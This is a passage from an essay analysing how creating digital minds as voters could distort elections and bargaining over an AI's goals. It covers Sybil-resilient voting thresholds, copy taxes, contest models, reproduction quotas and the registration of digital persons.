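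But the rule fails if supporters share the cost. In one of their examples, each side has two voters and an extra vote costs 0.15. If A's two voters agree to cast one extra vote each, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.3 for 0.15. To prevent this, the rule has to respond much less to the votes. With 60 votes against 40, the best such rule gives A a chance of

½ + c × (1/40 + 1/41 + … + 1/59),

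or about ½ + 0.41c. At a cost of 0.025, A's chance is now only 51%. A is certain to win only if an extra vote costs at least 1.22 times what winning is worth to a supporter.

This second result seems more relevant to created constituents, because each new one benefits every B supporter and so gives them all a reason to contribute. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to make such cooperation much easier. They warn that institutions designed on the assumption that people coordinate poorly, such as campaign finance laws, may need revision.

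### Requiring more than a majority for change

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, assume that some fake voters will always get through. They try to stop those voters from changing the status quo, the present state of affairs, against the wishes of the genuine ones. Suppose a fraction s of all voters is fake and every fake voter supports a change. The change should pass only if more than half of the genuine voters want it too. Genuine voters make up 1 − s of the total, so the change needs more than

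s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

of all votes. If a tenth of the voters are fake, the threshold is 55%.

The genuine voters must also be able to make a change that every fake voter opposes. Even if they all agree, they have only 1 − s of the votes, where s is the fake voters' share. The change needs more than (1 + s)/2, so s must be less than one-third. At one-third or above, the fake voters can veto any change. Below that, genuine voters can still win, but they may need unusually broad agreement. If a tenth of all voters are fake, a change may need support from just over 61% of the genuine ones, and if a fifth are fake, from more than 75%.

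Abstention makes this harder. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, suppose that genuine voters who abstain make up a fraction m of the electorate, and that all of them might oppose the change. The change still needs more than (1 + s)/2 of the whole electorate, but only 1 − s − m are left to vote for it, so the condition becomes 3s + 2m < 1. They prove that no rule does better. If the abstainers are a random sample of the genuine voters, the condition is the easier 3s + m < 1.

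Meir and colleagues mention a budget vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of eligible voters took part. At that turnout, even the easier condition fails once fake voters reach 2.5% of the electorate. Created constituents would probably vote every time, since their makers would have created them to vote.

Meir and colleagues show that raising the threshold is the same as adding imaginary votes for the status quo. If everyone votes, the rule adds one status quo vote for each fake voter and then takes a simple majority. Suppose A is the status quo in the 60-40 example and officials treat B's k newcomers as fake. B then has 40 + k votes and A has 60 + k, so B stays 20 votes behind however large k is.

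If B is the status quo, the same rule helps B's side. When ten newcomers vote for B, the rule adds ten imaginary votes for B, and the 60 to 60 tie leaves B in place. Under ordinary majority rule, B would need 20 newcomers to tie.

This is hard to defend if the newcomers are persons, because an imaginary vote cancels a newcomer's vote for change and in effect doubles one for the status quo. Officials could instead treat the newcomers as genuine voters, but then s would be zero, and B could again win with 21.

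Officials would also have to estimate s. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for example by looking at their Facebook profiles. This might reveal that an account has nobody behind it, but not why somebody created a real person. Officials would have to judge makers' motives to estimate the share of created constituents, and supporters of the status quo would have a reason to exaggerate that share. If they persuaded officials that a fifth of the voters were illegitimate, any change would need 60% of the vote.

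### Which status quo?

Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that every vote should include the status quo as an option. Otherwise, whoever lists the options can leave it out. A government could offer voters several new sites for a hospital without letting them keep it where it is. If there is no hospital yet, or a country is writing its first constitution, the status quo is to have none.

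This is a good reason to put the status quo on the ballot, but a weaker reason to give it extra, imaginary votes. If nobody has built the AI yet, the default may be no AI, which suits people who are content with the world as it is. If a company is already running the AI with goals it chose, those goals are the default, and the imaginary votes protect them.

Shapiro and Talmon also stress that the status quo changes as decisions take effect. B's side therefore needs to win only once, perhaps before anybody is checking for created voters, and the rule will then protect B.

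### How high a price would deter copying?

A price on new minds could discourage people from creating them without changing how anyone votes or bargains. In Nash bargaining, the first copy raises B's share of the prize from 40% to about 40.6%. If a copy costs 0.6% of the prize or more, B's side makes none. If it costs less, they keep making copies until the next one would cost more than it adds. The table assumes that B's supporters act together and that A's side creates no new minds.

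| Price of one copy, as a share of the prize | Copies B's side makes | B's share | Total cost, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 45% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 145 | 76% | 14.5% |
| 0.01% | 675 | 92% | 6.8% |
| 0.0001% | 7,646 | 99% | 0.8% |

A modest price per copy does little to deter copying. If each copy costs a ten-thousandth of the prize, B's side makes 675 copies and still ends up with about 86% of the prize after paying for them. If each costs a millionth, B's side gets nearly the whole prize and spends less than 1% of it on copies.

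In a larger population, each copy adds a smaller share. If 100 million founders are split 60-40, the first copy gains B only about six billionths of the prize. But the prize could be enormous. If it were worth $100 trillion, that share would be $600,000, far more than the $10 a month that Schwitzgebel imagines an AI costing to run.

A tax would have to be about that high to stop B's side altogether. People who wanted a digital child for ordinary reasons would have to pay it too, unless officials exempted makers without political motives, which would again require judging motives. The very rich might pay anyway if they cared enough about B to consider $600,000 a reasonable price for slightly more influence over the future.

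### A race between the two sides

A's side would probably respond by making copies of its own. Economists often use a model by Gordon Tullock for contests like this. Two sides spend x and y, measured as fractions of the prize, and each gets a share equal to its share of the total spending. The founders have little effect if minds are cheap, so the model can leave them out. The side that spends x then gains

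x/(x + y) − x.

The side spending x keeps adding to it until one more unit of spending gains it only one unit, which happens when y/(x + y)² = 1. For the side spending y, the condition is x/(x + y)² = 1. Both conditions hold only when x and y are each a quarter of the prize. Each side then gets half the prize, and together they spend half of its value. The rush before a fixed counting date had nearly the same result, with 4,900 new minds created for a prize worth 10,000.

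Making minds cheaper doesn't reduce the waste. If the price halves, each side makes twice as many minds and spends the same amount. Under a tax, the two sides still spend half the prize, but they create fewer minds that only cancel each other out, and some of the money goes to the public instead of into hardware.

The side that can create minds more cheaply has an advantage. If it pays half as much per mind as the other side, it gets two-thirds of the prize, although each side spends two-ninths of the prize. A richer side has a similar advantage if each dollar matters half as much to it as to the other side.

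### Promising not to create

Both sides would do better if neither created new minds. The table shows each side's percentage of the prize after subtracting the cost of its new minds, assuming each copy costs a ten-thousandth of the prize.

| Who creates new minds | A's side ends with | B's side ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 40 |
| Only B's side | 8 | 86 |
| Only A's side | 88 | 6 |
| Both | 26 | 25 |

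Each side therefore has a reason to promise not to create minds, but also a reason to break the promise if nobody will notice. Suppose inspectors either find all of a side's new minds or miss them all. If the only penalty is that the new minds don't count, inspectors have to catch a cheating side more than 98% of the time to deter it from making even one copy. If the side loses its entire share, catching it about half the time is enough.

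But the harsher penalty would also fall on B supporters who had nothing to do with the cheating. It would also give A's side a reason to create B supporters secretly and then report them. Once an AI's goals are permanent, nobody can take the share away, so inspectors have to find any new minds before the parties settle the goals.

Promises also become less stable with more parties. Each party may suspect that some other party is cheating, and a small party has little to lose if the agreement collapses. Bostrom and Shulman describe treaty bots that could help enforce an agreement, but they add that AI seems less clearly useful for reaching one.

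### Bonds, quotas and fewer splits

Regulators could limit creation directly. Besides bonds to cover a new mind's needs, Shulman and Bostrom suggest a limited number of permits to reproduce.

A bond would stop people from making minds that nobody could support, but it would do little against a rich party. At $10 a month, running a mind for a century would cost $12,000, so bonds for 21 newcomers would total $252,000. B's side might get some of that money back. The bond would also shrink as minds became cheaper to run, which is when creating voters would be most tempting.

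A quota could preserve the balance between the two sides only if both used it equally. Suppose 60 founders support A, 40 support B, and each gets a permit to make one copy of herself. If everyone uses her permit, A leads by 120 to 80. If only B's supporters do, B wins by 80 to 60. If people can sell permits, the rich can buy them. Even if they can't, A's supporters may have to create minds they don't want just to keep their lead.

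The law must also specify whether newcomers get permits. Schwitzgebel considers limiting AI persons to one split a year, but if every resulting mind may split again, one mind becomes 1,024 in ten years. In the 60-40 example, B would have a majority after one year if all its supporters split and none of A's did. To keep B below 60 for ten years, the law would have to limit B's growth to about 4% a year. B's numbers would then double about every 17 years, roughly the length of a short human generation.

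Denying permits to newcomers would prevent this growth, but then only the founders could reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such restrictions would infringe reproductive liberty if a state applied them to humans. They compare adapting this freedom for powerful AIs to campaign finance laws, which may limit how freely billionaires and corporations can speak. The comparison is a stronger argument for limiting a party that wants a million voters than for limiting someone who wants one child.

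Regulators might want limits on creating digital minds even if nobody were trying to win a vote. Bostrom and Shulman worry that without regulation, whichever minds reproduce fastest will override the values of existing governments and electorates. They also point out that firms and states may lack the natural concern for the minds they create that parents have for their children. A licensing system could therefore check whether a new mind would have a good life, as well as how many minds a party was making.

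### Making digital minds more like humans

Schwitzgebel also proposes a policy of designing digital persons to be humanlike. If they could not duplicate, split or merge at will, and took years to grow up, many existing rules about voting and parenthood would work for them. B's side would then have to raise its supporters, much as human families raise children, and some of them might disagree with it.

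Making digital minds impossible to copy or slow to mature could be a heavy burden on them. A digital person who can't be copied has no backup, so a fire could kill her. The law could allow one inactive backup, but if the hardware can store and restore a mind, somebody could try to run both versions. A very slow childhood would also deprive a digital person of years of independence, mainly to reassure other people.

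A humanlike mind might still have preferences that its creators chose. The B side could raise 21 such minds with an unusually strong liking for B, and all of them could vote, though raising them would take years. The policy would also have to cover every developer, because one that ignored it could produce voters much faster than the rest.

### Finding new minds and telling them apart

All of these limits require somebody to know which minds exist. Bostrom and Shulman suggest having digital inspectors search even private computers, and making the inspectors' source code public so that everyone can verify how they work. The same inspections could find minds that are being imprisoned or tortured. But new uses of cryptography may make some things easier to hide, and an organisation spread across many countries could survive action by any one state.

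Searching a digital person's hardware may amount to searching her mind. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a powerful AI could create other conscious beings inside its own mind, so regulation may have to cover its private thoughts. Exempting private thoughts would let B's side keep its newcomers there, but without an exemption digital citizens would have less privacy than any human.

A hidden digital mind can't vote without coming forward, so officials could check voters when they register instead of searching every computer. But if a mind was created without a licence, officials must either count her, which rewards her maker, or turn away a person who did nothing wrong. They face the same choice if she was created legally in another country. If an AI counts every living person in the world, no single country's limit on creation can protect the result.

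Officials would also have to check that each registration belonged to a different mind. Wagman and Conitzer's example of a small burden is solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for humans and hard for programs. A puzzle that kept programs out would also exclude digital voters, and if they could solve it, that would not show whether the same mind had solved it a thousand times.

Ordinary websites are far from solving this. In 2026, Moltbook could neither check that its "agents" were AIs nor detect one account running hundreds of them. If such agents are only tools, a site could count their owners instead, but digital persons would need votes of their own. Giving each mind a secret code wouldn't be enough, because copying the mind might copy the code. Secure hardware could tie the code to one machine, but several minds could take turns using that machine, and one mind could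 move between several machines.
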